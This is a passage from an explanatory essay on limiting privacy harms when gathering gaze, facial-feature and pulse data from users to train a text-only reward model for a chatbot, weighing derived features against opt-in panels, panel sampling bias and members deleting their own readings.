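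Keeping only derived features is a simpler option. A webcam that estimates gaze ten times a second produces 6,000 positions in ten minutes. If the answer has 12 paragraphs, the company could keep only the number of seconds the reader spent on each one and delete the rest. Nobody could later search those 12 numbers for signs of an eye disease, but someone could still learn from them that the reader spent 40 seconds on the paragraph about HIV tests.

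Extracted features are also less anonymous than they may seem. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* explains that emotion recognition systems extract features such as the position of the eyebrows and compare them with labelled examples. A company that deletes the video but keeps the eyebrow positions can still infer emotions from them later. Deleting the video also prevents anyone from checking whether the software misread some groups' faces more often than others'.

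An opt-in panel limits collection to volunteers. A few hundred people agree to sensors, and the company uses their data to train a reward model that takes only text as input, so everyone else benefits without being measured. Panel members still give up some privacy, though, and may be easy to identify in such a small group. If the company pays them, they may count as workers, and the EU ban would then apply again. A member who leaves can have her recordings deleted, but that doesn't change a model already trained on them unless the company retrains it.

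Panels can also misrepresent people who don't join. Suppose 30% of users dislike an overfamiliar chatbot, and these users tend to be private. If 5% of them join the panel, compared with 20% of everyone else, they will make up only about 10% of it. The company can correct for this by giving their data more weight, but only if it knows from ordinary ratings or surveys that they are underrepresented.

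Panel members could have more control if the company showed them each reading before using it, as people reread a comment before posting it. The woman who asked about divorce could then delete the jump in her pulse and keep the rest. People would probably delete their strongest reactions most often, so the company would lose some of the data it most wanted.
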